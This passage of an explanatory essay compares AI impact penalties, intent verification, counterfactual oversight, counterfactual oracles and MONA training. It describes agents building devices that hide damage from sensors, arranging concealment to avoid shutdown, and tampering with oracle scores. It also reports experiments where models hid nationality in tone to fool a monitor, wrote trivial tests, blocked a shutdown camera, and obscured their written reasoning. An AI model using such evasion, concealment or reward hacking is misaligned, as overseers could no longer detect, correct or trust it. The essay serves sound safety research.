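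Overman and Bayati compared the same models with and without a penalty applied when they chose an action. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure and rated each available action, while five smaller models scored the actions on ethics. Without the penalty, the agent's rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. With the penalty set to target a 15% violation rate, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5.

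The unconstrained choice is easy to find in this system because it is the action with the highest rating. But the exact greedy test would then forbid every lower-rated action that the penalty led the agent to choose, except the designated safe one. At the 15% setting, those choices didn't reduce the average reward. The ratings are also a model's assessment of each action rather than a calculation of how well the rest of the game could go.

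In a coding experiment from the same paper, the highest-rated option was sometimes dangerous by design. An agent wrote three patches for each problem. The patch it spent longest on had the highest rating, but there was a 50% chance that the agent had been secretly instructed to include a vulnerability in it. Always choosing that patch solved 29.0% of the problems but deployed a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases. The greedy test would have passed that patch and flagged the safer, middle-rated one.

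The existing method most similar to intent verification is a monitor for agents that operate a computer. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each proposed action serves the user's request, avoids unauthorized effects and contributes to the task directly or indirectly. An action doesn't have to be the best available, and exploration is allowed. The monitor approves obvious steps quickly and predicts the likely consequences of the others before deciding. This avoids the computation that planning requires and could accept careful work that Turner's formula would flag.

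Ning and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,264 human-labelled actions, 1,000 of them misaligned. With its best underlying model, the monitor caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable actions. If one failure ruled out a whole plan, as in Turner's scheme, and the errors were independent, an honest plan of 20 actions would pass only about a quarter of the time. Ning and colleagues avoid this by explaining the problem to the agent and letting it revise the action. But most of the misaligned actions in their test came from malicious instructions that the agent had encountered, and none came from an agent trying to reduce a penalty.

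### The agent as its own judge

Even with unlimited computing power, the formula would depend on the agent's own model of the world, and the agent may have a reason not to correct errors in that model.

Suppose the paperclip agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the scoop its device uses to collect scrap wire works. The expected benefit is then 0.0005, which is enough to pass the improvement test. If the agent first checked the scoop and found it broken, the device would fail the test and the agent would have to settle for a score of about 0.3 instead of 0.8. The agent does better by not checking, and neither version of the test requires it to look for information that might change the result.

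Turner thought in 2018 that an agent with an inaccurate model was unlikely to have a large impact unless someone had put it close to the means of having one. That may be true of an agent whose whole model is poor, but it is less reassuring when a capable agent's model has a few convenient errors.

Designers could use a separate model as the judge, as Ning and colleagues do. This removes the agent's control over the estimates, but the judge also has to estimate how much the agent could achieve. If the agent can use a method that the judge can't recognize, the first step of that method will look useless. A judge that more readily accepts unfamiliar steps will also let more evasions through. Human judgment would be easier to obtain, but people may also have difficulty estimating what the agent could achieve.

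### Producing a dangerous plan

The comparison also requires an estimate of what an agent would do without constraints. Turner said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that he thought very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI maximized them outright. If he is right, an accurate estimate for intent verification will often describe a catastrophic plan.

How much danger is added by computing an unconstrained optimizer's choices depends on the method. An exact planner has to consider the unconstrained plans anyway, and the test needs only their values. A learned value function also returns a value without describing the plan, although training it may involve letting an agent practise without the penalty. Rollouts carry out the plan in simulation. A second policy is an agent that has learned to pursue the goal without restraint, and someone could copy it or run it outside the simulator.

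If a language-model agent wrote out the unconstrained plan before each action, that plan would be in its context when it decided what to do. Computing the plan in a separate system would help, but the greedy test would still reveal some information about it, because each approved action other than ∅ is a step the unconstrained optimizer might take.

### Agents that don't maximize reward

Turner also told AXRP that a training process can produce an agent that doesn't pursue the objective its designers chose. The following year he argued more broadly against treating reward as an agent's goal, because in training a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns rewards for putting trash in a bin learns to recognize trash and pick it up, and may never care about the reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that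 try to maximize it.

A commenter objected that a network can learn to plan towards reward even if the training method does no planning, just as evolution produced people who plan how to win at Go. Turner has since said that reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect standard training to make reward a system's main aim.

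The formula is still meaningful under Turner's argument, because attainable goal utility depends on the goal and the model of the world and has a definite value whether or not any agent maximizes it. An agent can also evade the penalty without a motive. If it happens to put up a screen during training and its measured penalty falls, training may strengthen the habit even though the agent doesn't know about the penalty, and the formula could still flag the screen.

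But the argument makes a failed test weaker evidence of evasion. If an agent plans perfectly, a step that doesn't serve its goal needs another explanation, and the penalty is an obvious one. A trained network may also take useless steps that it learned by accident, and a strict test would flag those too. The unconstrained optimizer would then behave differently from both the network the designers have and the one they would get by removing the penalty.

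Designers could train several networks with the penalty and several without it, instead of estimating what an ideal optimizer would do. If only the penalized networks put up screens, the penalty is probably the cause. This comparison would provide evidence about real systems, but it would also flag honest care, such as the protective mat.

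## Counterfactual oversight as a partner or substitute

Turner's formula gives the protective mat and the evasion device the same result because neither makes any paperclips. A person who knew what each was for could easily tell them apart, but an agent may choose thousands of actions an hour, too many for anyone to review. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way for human judgment to guide every decision even though people are rarely consulted. He called this having a human in the counterfactual loop, or counterfactual oversight.

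### A coin flip before each decision

Whenever the system needs human feedback, it follows these steps:

1. It flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time.
2. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for a judgment, which can arrive long after the decision. On tails, it asks nobody.
3. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

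An agent that chooses ten actions a second makes 864,000 decisions a day. A person who reviewed 0.001% of them would see about nine a day and could spend an hour on each. A group could also do the reviewing. Christiano thought that a good prediction of such careful judgment might be better than a real person in the loop, who would have to decide quickly.

The predictor doesn't need superhuman ability, and it can learn from more than past reviews. If someone says "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the person would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes. A weaker system would have to ask more often. Christiano argued against ever lowering the probability of asking to zero, because reviewers need practice and the predictor needs some real answers to learn from.

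He argued that with a strong predictor, every failure is either a prediction error or a mistake the human overseer would also have made. An evasion that would fool a careful reviewer is the second kind, so better prediction won't prevent it.

### What random selection guarantees

Christiano's later post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, compares this scheme with ordinary supervised learning, in which designers train a system on labeled examples and then deploy it. The deployed system may face situations that the examples didn't cover, or it may have learned to rely on a coincidence in them. Under counterfactual oversight, any decision can become a training example, and a coin flip after the decision determines whether it does. Flipping the coin first works equally well if the system can't see or predict the result.

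The reviewed cases are then a random sample of all cases. If the system wrongly accepts 5% of evasions overall, it will wrongly accept about 5% of the evasions that people review. It can't behave better on the reviewed cases, because it can't distinguish them from the rest. The guarantee would fail if the system could predict the coin, though Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need cryptographically secure random numbers in practice.

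The guarantee covers average behaviour, so it gives little assurance about rare mistakes. If people review 1,000 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At Christiano's rate, 1,000 reviews correspond to 100 million decisions, which could include 300,000 errors. This may be acceptable when each error is small and the system keeps learning. But an agent may need to build an evasion device only once, and the chance that someone reviews that decision is one in 100,000. Even if someone does review it, their answer may come after the device is running.

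### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong used a similar design for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answer can make itself true. In Armstrong's example, an oracle predicts that a company's shares will become worthless, so investors and customers lose confidence and the company goes bankrupt. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could learn to give such answers deliberately.

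Armstrong's counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system then compares the erased answer with what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle earns nothing, so it has no incentive to influence them.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai describes counterfactual oversight as a counterfactual oracle whose task is to predict a human judgment. Besides random selection and continued learning, Dai emphasizes that the oracle must not influence the correct answer used to train it. For an agent in a workshop, this means reviewers shouldn't see the prediction "people would approve" before giving their own verdict. They also shouldn't judge from the later state of the workshop, because the agent's action may have changed what they can see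 there.

Turner objected in the comments that a real machine computes the score, and the oracle might find a way to influence it. He thought this left people running a system that was "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai first replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the answer stayed in a memory buffer and a simple program measured its distance from the correct one. But Dai then noticed that a system trained this way could have any of three aims:

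- An oracle that cares about the computed score would tamper with the program if it got the chance.
- An oracle that cares about the true distance would leave the program alone but might change the correct answer.
- Only an oracle that acts as though it can't influence the correct answer would be safe.

All three behave identically until an opportunity to cheat arises, so random reviews before then can't reveal which is which. Dai said this problem was harder than it had first seemed.

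Dai also listed problems that the design doesn't address. A hostile agent might one day control the training signal, and an oracle that foresaw this could start giving answers that suit that agent. The oracle might also believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will control the signal. An imperfect prediction of a person might describe someone with different values. Another commenter pointed out that several groups might run oracles for the same stock market. When one oracle's answer is erased, the other oracles' answers still move prices, so the oracles could learn manipulative predictions from one another unless they all share the same random event.

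These objections are most serious for a very capable system with its own goals. A less capable model that only classifies proposed actions has fewer ways to tamper with anything, which is a reason to keep the predictor separate from the agent.

### Two questions about the same action

Intent verification and counterfactual oversight both require estimating something that usually doesn't happen. Intent verification needs an estimate of what an optimizer would do with no penalty, and counterfactual oversight needs one of what a careful person would say.

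| | Optimizer with no penalty | Careful person |
|---|---|---|
| Mat and evasion device | Same result for both | Different answers, if the person understands them |
| Same action, described differently | The number doesn't change | The answer may change |
| Tiny benefit to the goal | Enough to pass the improvement test | The person can disregard it |
| Very small actions | Honest preparation may fail | Hard to judge without seeing the plan |
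| Very large actions | Useful work can hide a device | The person can object to one part, but may miss it |
| What the system has to estimate | The best score it could reach by the end of the epoch | One person's answer |

Human judgment is more useful than the formula when a device brings a tiny benefit, but it is more easily swayed by how the agent describes the device. The agent could truthfully describe the screen as "a cover that keeps dust off the wire", which a reviewer may approve, or as "a cover that blocks the damage sensor", which the reviewer would probably reject.

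Predicting one answer should also take much less computation than planning to the end of the epoch. But the prediction depends on learning what people value, which Turner wanted impact measures to avoid. He warned in 2018 that an impact measure based substantially on value learning would fail when the value learning did. Designers can reduce this dependence by asking reviewers a narrow question, such as whether an action prevents damage or only hides it. Reviewers then don't have to describe a good world, although they still have to decide what counts as damage.

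If the predictions were good enough, designers could have the agent choose whatever a careful person would approve and drop both the impact penalty and the test. Keeping the penalty makes sense if designers expect some predictions to be wrong, since it can still limit an action that the predicted person wrongly approves.

### A combined procedure

Designers could use the optimizer comparison to find suspicious actions, then use predicted human judgment to decide what to do about them. Neither Turner nor Christiano proposed this combination, and the following procedure is hypothetical and untested.

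1. The agent proposes an action, and the greedy test compares it with the unconstrained optimizer's best choice.
2. If the action passes, only the ordinary impact penalty applies.
3. If it fails, a separate predictor estimates whether a careful person would call the action restraint or evasion.
4. Predicted restraint receives no extra penalty. Predicted evasion receives the penalty of 1.01.
5. People review a random sample of the failed actions, and the predictor learns from their verdicts.

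Suppose the agent can make ten clips in ten steps, and the mat reduces the real damage of making nine clips from 1.1 to 0.2. Laying the mat and building the device each use up the first step, so both fail the greedy test and go to the predictor. A reviewer who understood both actions would classify laying the mat as restraint and building the device as evasion.

| Policy | Score without verification | Score with verification alone | Score with the combined procedure |
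|---|---|---|---|
| Make four clips, then stop | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lay the mat, then make nine clips | 0.7 | −0.31 | 0.7 |
| Build the device, then make nine clips | 0.8 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

With the combined procedure, the agent lays the mat and makes nine clips, causing a little more damage than if it stopped at four.

The procedure can use the greedy test because failing it no longer rules out an action. The test flags working at half speed, but the predictor can then allow it. The test also flags the screen that saves a hundredth of a clip, which the improvement test would miss.

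The comparison also makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them fail the greedy test, and people can review ten. Choosing at random from all the actions gives any particular evasion a 0.01% chance of review, while choosing only from the failures raises that to 10% for an evasion that failed the test. But the statistical guarantee then covers only actions that fail. A hidden guard that is the best remaining way to protect the clips would pass, and so would a helper with instructions that could be added without any loss, so people would also have to review some of the actions that pass.

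### Understanding why the agent chose an action

The agent can also look for a device that the predictor will accept. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of evasion devices and the agent considers 1,000 designs, the predictor will approve about ten. In the example, each of these would score 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the mat. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar problem in AI systems that do safety research, where optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that shared weights, data and training can make AI systems' errors more correlated, so a predictor built from the same model as the agent might overlook the same things.

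More careful reviewers help only if they can find out why the agent chose an action. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Even a reviewer cleverer than the system can miss bad actions, because some are easier to carry out than to detect. A system that writes novels might copy one and disguise the copying with simple substitutions. A reader could spot this by comparing the two books, but would first have to know which one was copied.

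In a discussion of this problem, someone suggested that overseers could ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. The reply was that people who devise an action usually understand why it works, but they may not understand one found by a powerful search.

Christiano suggested training systems to produce a report with each action. A novel-writing system could list the works it had drawn on, and designers would reward it for an informative report even when it exposed plagiarism. The paperclip agent could list everything the screen covers, including the damage sensor. The approach works when reviewers know what the report should contain, but specifying a report that would expose every kind of evasion is harder.

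The optimizer comparison can supply some of the missing information. It can show that the screen saves only 0.001 of the goal utility and takes a step that could have made a whole clip. The penalty calculation can show that the screen also lowers the measured penalty by 1.0. A reviewer can then see that the dust is a poor explanation for the screen and look for another one. The same figures would also make the mat look suspicious, so the reviewer still has to examine what each object does to the workshop.

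### Caution and concealment

AUP gives an agent a separate reason to account for people's reactions, because an action that changes the chance of shutdown also changes every attainable utility. To strengthen this effect, Turner suggested that people commit to leaving the agent on until the epoch ends, a built-in warning goes off, or they see the agent behave badly. The chance of shutdown would then depend largely on whether people disapproved of what the agent did.

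Suppose people would be 30 percentage points more likely to switch the agent off if they noticed damage to the workshop. If every goal in the penalty is otherwise fully attainable, causing visible damage carries a penalty of 0.3, or 0.6 with the impact unit of 0.5 used earlier. The agent can avoid this penalty by not causing the damage, but it can avoid almost as much by hiding the damage, since a 1% chance of anyone noticing reduces the penalty to 0.006.

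AUP discourages the agent from hiding damage it has already caused. If the agent does nothing, it has a 30% chance of being shut down. Hiding the damage would lower that chance to 0.3%, and AUP penalizes the resulting increase in the agent's prospects by about 0.59 after scaling. But arranging the concealment before causing the damage may carry little penalty, because there is nothing to discover yet.

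Shah thought approval could help an AUP agent recognize some of what people want, but that this would depend heavily on the situation. He also pointed out that almost any action might make shutdown slightly more likely, which could leave the agent unable to act. He argued that AUP becomes less independent of human values the more it relies on approval. Another commenter worried that an agent might extort a group of people and force them to keep quiet. Turner replied that the agent would have to be extremely sure of keeping the secret, which he thought unlikely. That is a reason to expect caution from an agent that people watch closely, but it gives less protection against one that is good at hiding things.

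The threat of shutdown can also make the optimizer comparison fail. Suppose the evasion device also hides damage from people, who would otherwise stop the machine after four clips. An unconstrained optimizer would then build the device too. Building it first leaves 0.9, while idling for a step leaves 0.8, because the optimizer would build the device at the second step and then make eight clips. Making a clip first and building the device next also leaves 0.9. The device therefore passes both versions of the test, and the combined procedure never sends it to the predictor. A random review of passing actions might find it, but only if the reviewer could tell what it was for.

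### Approval for single steps

A training method from Google DeepMind removes some of the motive for building such devices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its present reward plus the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, training favours the action a with the highest

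r_I(a) + r_A(a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next.

An evasion device pays off by lowering penalties at later steps, but MONA training doesn't count those steps in the reward for building it. The training therefore encourages an agent to build the device only if the overseer thinks it is useful. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the device as evasion, because a step with no apparent purpose earns no approval. However, an overseer who expects the mat to prevent damage might still approve it.

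Farquhar and colleagues prove this using instrumental control incentives, which Carey also used. A MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it does have one to control its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

The safest way for the overseer to form the estimate is to consider how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. For example, an overseer who would finish the handmade paperclip can approve its first step, which Turner's formula flags. With this method, however, the agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't complete. A less restrictive overseer would estimate the action's usefulness assuming that the agent will finish the work.

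#### What the experiments found

In one of the three experiments, an agent in a small grid world earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was meant to end the episode after the first box. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, but the MONA agent didn't. Turner's test would probably have allowed this trick, because an optimizer maximizing the number of boxes in the hole would block the camera too.

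In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The third experiment is closest to penalty evasion. A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

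The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. In its summaries, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioned those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced this model's performance but barely affected the MONA agent's, which was about as good as possible for an agent that ignored nationality.

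The experiment with the first model shows that a model can learn to get around a monitor by hiding what it is doing, but not that the monitor's penalty taught it to. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still used the hidden signal. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

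The researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. They had an unchanging copy of a model make the loan decision from each summary, and used its decision as the approval score. The agent soon went back to conveying nationality through the summary's tone. This supports having reviewers judge an action without seeing its results, even if they judge it much later.

#### Limits of step-by-step approval

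MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour that pays off within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The paperclip agent could put up the screen in one movement and persuade the overseer that the screen was there to keep off dust.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that people can judge accurately, as long as no single step could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. With a very capable agent, the longest safe step might be too short to be practical. The improvement test also becomes less useful with large actions, but human reviewers could be unable to interpret very small ones.

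MONA can also prevent agents from learning good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too limited to justify the loss of performance, but proposed it for much stronger ones.

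### Visible reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can read it for signs of the model's purpose. If the paperclip agent wrote that it was putting up a screen to block the damage sensor, the reviewer would have an explanation that comparing the agent's actions with the optimizer's can't supply.

Reasoning that doesn't mention evasion is much weaker evidence. The monitor in the loan experiment had access to everything the model wrote and still missed the signal. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. If incriminating reasoning were penalized, the model could learn to evade that penalty too.

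Visible reasoning has also become less informative as models have improved. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked to, they are better than earlier models at controlling what their written reasoning reveals.

In the combined procedure, designers could therefore also send an action to review when the agent's reasoning is incriminating, even if the action passes the greedy test. They shouldn't let innocent-looking reasoning clear an action that fails the test, since an agent that can hide damage from a sensor may also be able to leave its purpose out of its written reasoning.
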